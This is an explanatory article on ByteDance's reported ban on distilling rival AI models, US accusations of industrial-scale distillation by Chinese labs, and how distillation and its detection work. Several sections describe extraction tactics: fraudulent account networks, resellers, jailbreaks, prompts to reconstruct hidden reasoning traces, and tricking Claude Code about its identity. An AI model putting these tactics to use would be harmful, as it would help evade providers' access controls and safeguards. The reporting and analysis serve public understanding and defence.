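# US distillation accusations, sanction threats and ByteDance's rule against distilling rival models

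## ByteDance, its Seed lab and what distillation means

In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese technology company ByteDance, reportedly told its AI research lab, Seed, not to rely on distillation. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The American news site The Information published the remarks on August 5, and the state-backed Chinese outlet The Paper followed a day later, Reuters reported. About two weeks earlier, US officials had threatened Chinese companies with financial sanctions and trade blacklists over the distillation of American models. People close to ByteDance told The Information that the company's long dispute with the US government over its video app TikTok was part of the reason for the decision, according to Sunil (2026), in *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming says company won’t rely on AI distillation*.

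The August accounts all relied on unnamed insiders. 杨 (2026), in *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力*, attributes The Information's story to two ByteDance employees, and 罗 (2026), in *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型*, cites a separate source inside the company for the Beijing News. On December 3, Zhu Wenjia, a Seed manager, explained at a ByteDance event why the lab does not distil, in a talk that 邓 and 张 (2026) summarize in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*. The refusal is therefore now on the record, but most of what outsiders know about its exact terms still comes from anonymous sources.

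### The company and the lab

ByteDance, founded in 2012 and based in Beijing, runs TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. The Information's company profile, *ByteDance*, lists Zhang as founder and Liang Rubo as chief executive. Zhang has kept a low public profile in recent years but follows the AI work closely. Sunil cites a South China Morning Post report that Zhang sits in on Seed's core technology reviews and reads OpenAI's papers late into the night. Zhang also seems to make the final decisions on distillation. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, which summarises a report by the Chinese outlet Guixinren, describes Zhang personally rejecting researchers' proposal for an exception.

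Seed builds the models behind ByteDance's consumer products. The main one is Doubao, an AI assistant that the Into Asia podcast episode *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* calls China's most-used chatbot. The episode's guest, Zhang Chi, worked at Seed from 2025 to 2026 and says it launched in late 2023 or 2024. It absorbed most of an older research group, the ByteDance AI Lab. Zhang Chi says the largest part of Seed works on language models, with separate teams for pre-training (the long first phase, on huge quantities of text), post-training (the later phase, which shapes the model with examples and rewards) and evaluation. Other groups work on video generation and on AI for science. 邓 and 张 write that Wu Yonghui leads the lab and reports directly to ByteDance's top management, and that staff receive their own "Doubao shares". In August the lab reorganised its foundation-model team amid reported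 plans for a model with 5 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026).

Seed is well funded but behind its strongest rivals. 邓 and 张 cite a Bloomberg report from May that ByteDance's management was considering capital spending of $70 billion this year and $100 billion in 2027. But Zhu conceded in December that ByteDance still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of GPT and Claude, by a fairly clear margin. In April, Zhang Chi doubted that Seed was even first in China. A lab in this position, with easy access to strong rival models, has an obvious reason to want to distil them.

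Seed's models are mostly closed, so outsiders can use them only through ByteDance's service and on its terms. 杨 notes that this makes ByteDance an exception among the big Chinese AI developers, whose main releases are open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them, subject to a licence. ByteDance has also released some open-weight models, such as Seed-OSS in 2025. Its recent work leans towards software agents. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) presents a model for tasks that involve many steps, tools and feedback from the environment. These tasks require abilities close to those that Anthropic says other Chinese labs tried to extract from Claude.

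### How distillation works

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which describes compressing a large, slow network, or a group of networks, into one small enough to serve to many users. The paper credits the basic idea to earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. The large model is now usually called the teacher and the small one the student. The method works because a trained model gives a probability to every possible answer, and even the probabilities of wrong answers are informative. An image classifier shown a BMW may give a very low probability to "garbage truck" but a far lower one to "carrot". A student that copies these probabilities learns how the teacher generalises as well as which answer it ranks highest.

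Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one, trained in the ordinary way without special precautions against overfitting, made 146. When they added only the task of matching the large network's probabilities, the small network's errors fell to 74. In another variant, they removed every example of the digit 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected one skewed setting, the network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

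With today's language models the procedure usually has four steps. Suppose a lab wants its model to be better at mathematics.

1. The lab gathers or writes a large set of prompts, here mathematics problems, weighted towards whatever its own model does badly.
2. It sends each prompt to the teacher and stores the reply. With a closed model the prompts normally travel through an API (application programming interface), the channel through which software sends requests to a model and receives its answers.
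3. It filters the replies. It can throw out solutions whose final answer is wrong, along with duplicates, refusals and muddled explanations.
4. It trains the student to predict the surviving replies, token by token, when given the same prompts. A token is a word or a piece of one.

The student learns from text the teacher writes, while the teacher's parameters never leave its owner's servers. That text can include a reasoning trace (the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer) if the owner exposes one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also describes labs using Claude to grade another model's work and to generate tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards.

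Distillation is attractive because it is cheap. Zhang Chi compares paying a skilled person to write a good solution to a mathematics problem, which is slow, with asking Claude, GPT or Gemini and copying the answer into the training data. But Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reports many cases in which training on a particular teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse. He adds that reinforcement learning at scale limits how much distillation can help, because the student has to practise on its own attempts and another model's text cannot replace them.

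### Matching probabilities and copying text

Two standard training objectives go under the name of distillation, and they need different access to the teacher.

In the classical form the student matches the teacher's full probabilities at each token. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, write as

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

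where P is the teacher's distribution, Q is the student's and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is", and pretend that only three continuations exist. The teacher gives Canberra 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1. The student, less sure of its geography, gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With natural logarithms the sum is

0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.392 − 0.139 − 0.069 ≈ 0.184

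or about 0.18 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Training pushes this number towards zero, which it reaches only when the two distributions are identical. Each step changes the student's internal score for a token in proportion to the gap between the two models' probabilities. The score for Canberra goes up because the student's probability is 0.3 too low, and the scores for Sydney and Melbourne go down. If after some steps the student gives the three cities probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the divergence has fallen to about 0.023. A real training run does this across billions of tokens, and a small student rarely matches its teacher exactly.

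Some researchers swap P and Q in the formula. Swift and Psounis explain that the version above tends to produce a student that covers everything the teacher might write, including some nonsense, while the reversed version favours a narrower set of accurate answers. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) says recent methods increasingly use the reversed version because it performs better in tests, but also finds that this version makes students overconfident.

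All of this requires the teacher's probabilities, which the owner of a closed model generally does not share. Lambert says the technical form of distillation is impossible through commercial APIs, which return text and too little else. An outsider can still use the second form, ordinary next-token training on text the teacher has written. If the teacher replies "Canberra", the student's loss is −ln(0.4), or about 0.92, and training lowers it by making "Canberra" more likely. The outsider does not see the teacher's probabilities of 0.2 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne.

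Repeated sampling can still reveal the teacher's probabilities. Someone who sent the same prompt a thousand times would get about 700 replies of Canberra, 200 of Sydney and 100 of Melbourne. The student's average loss over those replies would be about 0.986, which is the KL divergence of 0.184 plus 0.802 for the teacher's own uncertainty. Training the student cannot change the second term, so minimising the average loss also minimises the KL divergence. Given enough samples, copying text therefore has the same result as matching probabilities, but it takes more queries and adds noise. This is one reason the number of exchanges matters so much in the accusations against Chinese labs.

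In practice a copier may not need many samples per prompt. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had a translation model translate its whole training set, kept one high-scoring output per sentence and trained a small student on those outputs. A single output accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability on average for one language pair and 2.3% for the other. Students trained on this text still did better than students trained on word-by-word probabilities in English-to-German translation, and about as well in Thai-to-English. The best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. These results show that withholding the probabilities gives little protection against copying, but the models were tiny by current standards, so the figures are little guide to how much a modern lab would gain.

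Open-weight models have no such limit. Anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model on private hardware, read every probability and use either objective, and the developer has no record of the prompts.

### Four cases

Distillation can be routine engineering or can draw an accusation from the White House, depending on whose model is the teacher and how the lab got access to it.

Self-distillation, in which a company uses only its own models as the source, is uncontroversial. Anthropic, the most vocal accuser of the Chinese labs, calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says that frontier labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. ByteDance's reported rule also allows self-distillation.

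Distilling a licensed open-weight model is also ordinary practice where the licence permits it, though terms vary. ByteDance released Seed-OSS under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free use, modification and redistribution, including in commercial products, VentureBeat reported. The Trump administration defended open-weight models in the same week in July that it accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of copying Claude, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). ByteDance's rule is stricter than industry custom, since it reportedly bars distilling rivals' open-weight models too. If the accusation against Moonshot is right, a lab that distilled its open-weight model Kimi K3 would be learning indirectly from Claude, even under a valid licence.

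The dispute starts with developers distilling closed models against the terms of use. Providers have long forbidden customers to use outputs for competing models, and Lambert recalls that American academics and open-model builders worried considerably about this until 2024, when the worry faded. No provider had taken action against the smaller builders. Elon Musk testified in a California court that his AI company, xAI, had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models, according to TechRound, which cited The New York Times. The practice breaches contracts but is fairly common, and people disagree about whether it deserves a harsher penalty than closing the account.

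The US government objects to covert, large-scale distillation. Anthropic describes networks of fraudulent accounts and resellers, and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at the same narrow ability. For a Chinese lab that wants to learn from Claude, a breach of terms can easily become a covert operation. Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the lab has to get around that restriction before it can send a prompt.

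Both the American and Chinese camps accept distillation as a technique. A White House memorandum of April 23 recognises a legitimate role for it, as IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes. A Fudan University commentary, *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), calls it a "widely accepted industry technique" and treats the American campaign as politics. The two camps disagree over whether concealment and volume turn distillation into theft. Anthropic has accused five Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba) of crossing that line, but it has not accused ByteDance.

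## Who accused which Chinese companies, and how they replied

The accusations began with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose reasoning model R1 shook the American AI industry in January 2025. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. OpenAI said it had worked with Microsoft to find accounts trying to distil its models, and had blocked them. It declined to detail its evidence about DeepSeek, Fortune (2025) reported.

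By the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government had between them accused six Chinese companies of distillation. ByteDance was not one of the six.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. OpenAI complained of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to the Reuters report in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. It said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees, who had found ways around its access restrictions, partly through unauthorised resellers. It traced such activity mostly to China and occasionally to Russia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, did not immediately respond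 to Reuters. Google also reported an attack that month, involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic published a longer account on February 23. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of those exchanges. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

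Moonshot had over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at coding, data analysis, tool use and computer use. Later it tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek had only about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. Some of its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Others had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, so that the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Still others asked for harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thought DeepSeek wanted these to teach its own models to avoid subjects that Chinese censors dislike.

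To get around Anthropic's ban on sales in China, the labs bought access from resellers that run large pools of accounts. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with those of unrelated customers. The totals therefore depend partly on Anthropic's judgement about which traffic counted as distillation. Anthropic said it was highly confident about which lab was behind each campaign. It described the kinds of account and network data it relied on but did not publish the data.

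Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each found a breach of their terms of service, "i.e. a contractual violation" (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Companies normally take a breach of contract to court, but OpenAI and Anthropic took theirs to Congress and the press. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, that American companies prefer lobbying to lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation (Caixin Global, 2026, *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds*).

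### The White House memorandum of April

The US government made its own accusation on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed memorandum NSTM-4. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memo, in which Kratsios wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, run by foreign entities based mainly in China. The memo describes the use of proxy accounts to avoid detection and of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios added that the campaigns can strip out safeguards and let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

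Kratsios promised to share information with American AI companies, help them build defences and "explore" ways of holding the culprits accountable. But the memo named no company, as Even Keel News (2026) pointed out. Less publicly, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats the next day, April 24, to warn their foreign counterparts about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

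These were the same three companies that Anthropic had named in February. Anthropic had also said that it was passing technical indicators to "relevant authorities", so the matching names are weak evidence that the government confirmed the accusations independently. The government may have had its own intelligence, as Kratsios implied, but nothing it released that spring shows whether it did. Just Security, which favours sanctions, conceded that the debate had until then rested on disclosures by the targeted labs.

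China answered within a day. In Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American claims "utterly groundless". The Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Both replies were short and general, and neither addressed the numbers Anthropic had published.

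### Anthropic's letter about Alibaba

Anthropic made its largest accusation in a June 10 letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That is well above the total for the three February campaigns combined. Anthropic dated the campaign from April 22 to June 5, which works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day. If the dates are right, the campaign began the day before the White House memorandum and continued for six weeks after it. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

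Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. A cheap Chinese model that does most of what Claude can do takes customers from Anthropic, whether or not anyone distilled it. In Fortune, Osmonbekov (2026) connected the Alibaba dispute with Anthropic's commercial position and noted that Anthropic was asking for government help against conduct that existing export controls do not cover. Anthropic also has a policy interest, because it has long supported limits on chip exports to China, and it argued in February that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent of American technology than it is. These interests do not make its figures false. Only Anthropic and the resellers can see most of the traffic, so a disinterested party could hardly have made the accusation, and nobody outside has checked the count.

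### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on July 16 and claimed world-class results on several benchmarks. Around July 21, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude on a large scale to build K3 and of getting access to banned Nvidia chips. Within hours, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, praised the model in an interview but said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

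Other American companies were uneasy about the government's direction, especially once Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials began to talk of sanctions. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a joint letter also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to Caixin Global, the signatories described distillation as an essential and ubiquitous technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised data collection. Microsoft had helped to accuse DeepSeek eighteen months earlier, which is compatible with signing the letter because it left room for legal action against unlawful extraction. But the signatories did not want a campaign against distillation itself. Several of them have a commercial interest in the matter. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs models, and Hugging Face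 depends on a steady supply of open-weight releases.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) gave its first detailed reply on July 27. It said the American charges had no basis in fact or law and called them "a typical form of AI hegemonism". As evidence of independent work, it said that Chinese models come out very soon after the leading American ones and that some are already ahead in certain abilities. It also said that many American AI companies have distilled Chinese models, and that American businesses themselves oppose sanctions, citing a request from nearly 200 US startups that their government not cut off access to Chinese open-source models.

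The argument from release dates is the weakest. A short gap between releases leaves little time to collect data and train on it, but Anthropic says MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, and a lab can add distilled data late in training, when most of the work is done. A Chinese lead in some ability is better evidence, since a student model has nothing to copy where it is ahead of its teacher, but it is little evidence about the abilities in which the Chinese model was behind.

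CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with a short commentary, points to a tension in the ministry's reply. The ministry rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but in the same statement argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but a government that thought its companies hadn't distilled American models would have less need to argue that the practice is widespread.

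### The intelligence agencies' advisory of September 8

The most detailed official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory (AA26-251A) from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of taking "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They said the companies gained access through cloud providers, grey-market resellers, services that pass requests on to many models, and the American developers' own APIs.

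For each company the agencies said which American models it had used, and roughly when:

- DeepSeek, from late 2024 to mid-2025, drew on twelve models to train V3 and R1. The agencies called its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data.
- Moonshot, from mid-2025 at the latest, took "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train its predecessor, Kimi K2.
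- Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve software engineering, customer-service dialogue and other skills.
- MiniMax used Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 for its M2 model. It also tried to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, believe that it was a MiniMax product.
- StepFun used models from Anthropic and OpenAI between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4 model.
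- Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, and had also used Claude Opus.

This is far more specific than the April memorandum, but for DeepSeek and Moonshot the agencies gave only models, skills and approximate dates, without any logs or account records. Some of the dates are also inconsistent. The DeepSeek entry covers the period up to mid-2025, yet includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 came out in January 2025, and DeepSeek updated it around the middle of the year. The updated version could have learned from some of the listed models, but not from those that did not yet exist. Perhaps the agencies merged several periods of activity into one. Either way, the entry is not a reliable record of what went into R1.

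The eighteen models in the Moonshot entry include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, under a licence that permits commercial use. Distilling it requires no fraudulent account and breaks no restriction on access from China. The agencies acknowledged that distillation can be legitimate, but their list does not separate permitted sources from forbidden ones.

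China replied the next day. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry called the advisory unfounded and credited Chinese AI to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The Ministry of Commerce gave a longer reply, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It described distillation as "inherently a neutral technical method" that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and said the US allegations of "industrial-scale" distillation had no factual or legal basis. This wording is narrower than a denial that Chinese companies distil American models at all. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI companies, but offered to discuss the matter in talks that the two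 presidents had already agreed to hold.

The ministry repeated its charge of double standards, saying that American companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. This is fair as a point about the technique, but the ministry's own example was China's open-source models, which it said companies everywhere, including American ones, are free to use. An American company can distil one of these under its licence without hiding who it is, while a Chinese lab that wants Claude's outputs has to hide its identity. The ministry also called broad geographic restrictions in American user agreements unfair terms, imposed by companies that abuse a strong market position. On this view, the breach of terms that the American case depends on is not much of an offence. The two governments therefore disagree about whether a company may refuse to sell to a whole country and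 then treat evasion as theft, and evidence about accounts and exchanges would not settle that disagreement.

Chen and Li (2026) wrote in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state media outlet Global Times, that the agencies had provided no evidence.

### OpenAI's charge against Moonshot

On September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Brockman had declined to make that accusation in July. The campaign had targeted reasoning traces that OpenAI does not show to users. According to Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI logged 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts before it cut them off. OpenAI said it had been disrupting the campaign since July.

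OpenAI attributed only parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI's numbers are also much smaller than Anthropic's, at four requests per account against more than a thousand in the Alibaba case. But OpenAI counted attempts to get one closely guarded kind of output, while Anthropic counted every exchange in a campaign, so the totals are not a fair measure of which campaign did more damage.

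### How much data the accusations describe

Anthropic's February total of 16 million exchanges sounds enormous. Suppose that each exchange gave the copier 1,000 tokens of usable text. The total would be

16,000,000 × 1,000 = 16 billion tokens

which is in line with the "billions of tokens" in the September advisory. Toner describes the training sets of leading models as including collections of text several trillion words long. In a pre-training corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 16 billion would make up 0.16%. The assumed length could easily be wrong, since an exchange in a long coding task may be much longer. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the share would still be only 1.6%.

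Distilled text is more useful in post-training, which needs far less data than pre-training and depends much more on data quality. A lab would therefore use this text there instead of adding it to its pre-training corpus, which is mostly ordinary writing scraped from the internet. Distilled text also replaces a great deal of human work. If a skilled person needed an hour to write each answer, 16 million answers would take 8,000 people about a year.

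Some outputs are more useful for training than their length suggests. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* explains that reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop, and that a collection of reasoning traces lets a smaller model imitate the result without the same investment. That is why 16,000 requests for hidden reasoning could worry OpenAI. The grades and practice tasks that Anthropic says the labs collected are also more useful than their length suggests. A student model can attempt one good task many times during reinforcement learning, so a few thousand tokens of task description can support a lot of training.

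The volumes are large enough to help a lab considerably, but they are not enough to support the agencies' boldest claim, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' AI strategy. The agencies inferred this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone cannot show how much worse Kimi K3 or Qwen would have been without the distilled data, and nobody outside the labs has measured that. Toner told the Senate that distillation probably gives Chinese developers some benefit but is unlikely to be the only, or even the main, reason they keep up. She pointed to the inventiveness of Chinese researchers and to other ways of acquiring American technology, such as hacking and insiders. She testified before the Alibaba letter and the advisory, which raised the known volume considerably but added little information about its effect.

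### The companies that no list includes

The table shows the accusations made by the end of September 2026. Figures are numbers of exchanges unless the table describes them otherwise.

| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | January 2025; February 2026 | February 2026: over 150,000 | State Department message, April 2026 (reported); advisory, September 2026 |
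| Moonshot AI | September 2026: 16,000 extraction requests | February 2026: over 3.4 million | State Department message, April 2026 (reported); Kratsios, July 2026; advisory, September 2026 |
| MiniMax | – | February 2026: over 13 million | State Department message, April 2026 (reported); advisory, September 2026 |
| Alibaba | – | June 2026: over 28.8 million | Advisory, September 2026 |
| Z.ai | – | Also accused | Advisory, September 2026 |
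| StepFun | – | – | Advisory, September 2026 |
| ByteDance | – | – | – |
| Tencent | – | – | – |
| Baidu | – | – | – |

ByteDance is one of at least three large Chinese developers missing from these lists, and there may be others. Some press coverage has called it the only major Chinese lab that the Americans have not accused, but the last two rows of the table contradict this. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, is a major developer. According to Chen and Li, its Hunyuan Hy4-preview was the most used model in the week to September 6 on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, and processed 14.7 trillion tokens there. Its usage had jumped 379% in a week, so it may not have stayed first for long, and OpenRouter covers only part of the market. Baidu is perhaps less prominent than it was, but FDD still counts it among China's major AI providers,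 alongside Alibaba.

A company's absence from the lists is also limited evidence that it didn't distill a rival's model. The lists contain only campaigns that American companies or agencies detected, traced to a particular lab and decided to make public, so a lab whose resellers hid its identity well would be missing. The lists have kept growing. Alibaba was on none of them until June 2026, although the agencies now date its distillation to late 2025, and StepFun first appeared in September.

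## What the evidence of distillation can and cannot show

To prove distillation, an accuser has to show that a lab collected another model's outputs and then trained on them. The other model's owner can usually document the collection but not the training. Tests on the suspected model can show that it resembles the other model, but not why. Documents and insiders' accounts can describe the training, but they often cover only one project, and outsiders rarely see them.

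### Account records

A provider can see every prompt sent to its model, every reply, and the account, payment details and network address behind each request. It can link accounts that pay from the same source or send near-identical prompts at the same hours. ASIS International reports that the White House memorandum of April mentions "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", a figure that probably came from the providers' own records. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that such detection needs the provider's logs and infrastructure, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

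Such records are good evidence of who asked for what, although resellers make it harder to link requests to a particular lab by mixing its traffic with that of other customers. They are weaker evidence of purpose. A lab may send a rival's model thousands of questions just to compare it with its own. Its programmers may also use Claude to write code, which breaks Anthropic's terms in China but is not distillation unless the lab trains on the results. Some prompts are hard to explain in these ways, since a lab that only wanted working code would have little reason to ask for hidden reasoning. But the filtering and training happen on the lab's own servers, where the provider can't observe them, so Anthropic can count 28.8 million exchanges without knowing how many were used to train a Qwen model.

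### Wrong names and similar answers

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure distillation from the outside. It found high degrees of distillation in most well-known models, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. Most of the researchers came from Chinese universities and institutes, and one came from 01.AI, a Chinese AI company. They first circulated the paper in January 2025, well before the current dispute.

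The first test checked whether models would misstate their identity. Starting from 50 prompts, an automated jailbreaking tool tried to override each model's trained identity and get it to say who built it. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the answers contradicted the facts. Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious answers most often, while Doubao and Claude gave almost none. On a strict count, limited to answers in which a model claimed to be another known model, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 each scored 0.25, or about one attempt in four. Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude.

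The same paper gives good reason to distrust a clean score. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 0.211 on the strict count before it was trained to follow instructions, and 0.000 afterwards. Lee and colleagues describe the earlier versions of such models as more distilled, but the later version is the earlier one with further training. More likely, the extra training taught the model its own name. Doubao's clean score could therefore mean that ByteDance did not distil, or only that it trained Doubao to identify itself correctly.

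The second test compared answers to questions in general reasoning, mathematics and everyday chat. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely its style, logic and content matched the answer from GPT-4o's August 2024 version. The researchers also calculated simpler measures, such as the overlap in pairs of adjacent words, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Judged similarity to GPT-4o | Word-pair overlap |
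|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 | 0.213 |
| Doubao-Pro-32k | 3.720 | 0.216 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 0.189 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.880 | 0.164 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.174 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.240 | 0.269 |

Qwen-Max's answers were almost as close to GPT-4o's as those of OpenAI's own earlier version, which looks suspicious. Doubao was well below that on the judged score but practically level with DeepSeek-V3 on word pairs, so its good result depends partly on the choice of measure. Similar answers can also have innocent causes. Two good models will often solve a mathematics problem in the same way, and most developers train on much the same web pages.

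The study tested a version of Doubao from December 2024. Its result is mild evidence in favour of ByteDance's practice at that time, but it doesn't cover the models Seed has built since.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Rawat and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, with one co-author at OpenAI, have a better method. They found that it is very hard to identify a teacher by looking at the student alone, but much easier with an earlier version of the student for comparison. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and measure how well the old and new versions predict each one's text. The score for a candidate is

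score = (old version's loss on the text) − (new version's loss on the text)

where loss is the average penalty per token for predicting the text badly. Here is an example with invented numbers. On teacher A's text the loss falls from 1.40 to 1.10, so A scores 0.30. On teacher B's text it falls from 0.95 to 0.90, so B scores 0.05. The new model still finds B's text easier, perhaps because B writes more predictably, but it has improved far more on A's. A is therefore the likelier teacher.

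To test this, the researchers trained 24 small students on the outputs of three known teachers and kept the 19 that improved. Their method identified the right teacher, out of four candidates, for all 19. Using only the new model's loss, they never identified the right teacher for the students of two of the three teachers. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1, out of ten candidates, as the teacher of each of seven public models whose makers had openly used R1's outputs.

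But those tests assumed that the true teacher was on the list. An investigator usually has to decide whether there was any distillation at all, and the method was much worse at that. A threshold that was right in 85.5% of the researchers' own test cases was right in only 53.6% of cases with the public models. Setting the threshold on other students of R1 raised accuracy on the public models to 92.9%. When the researchers tested their own students with a teacher they had not used to set the threshold, accuracy was only 60.5%, and the test wrongly flagged a substitute teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

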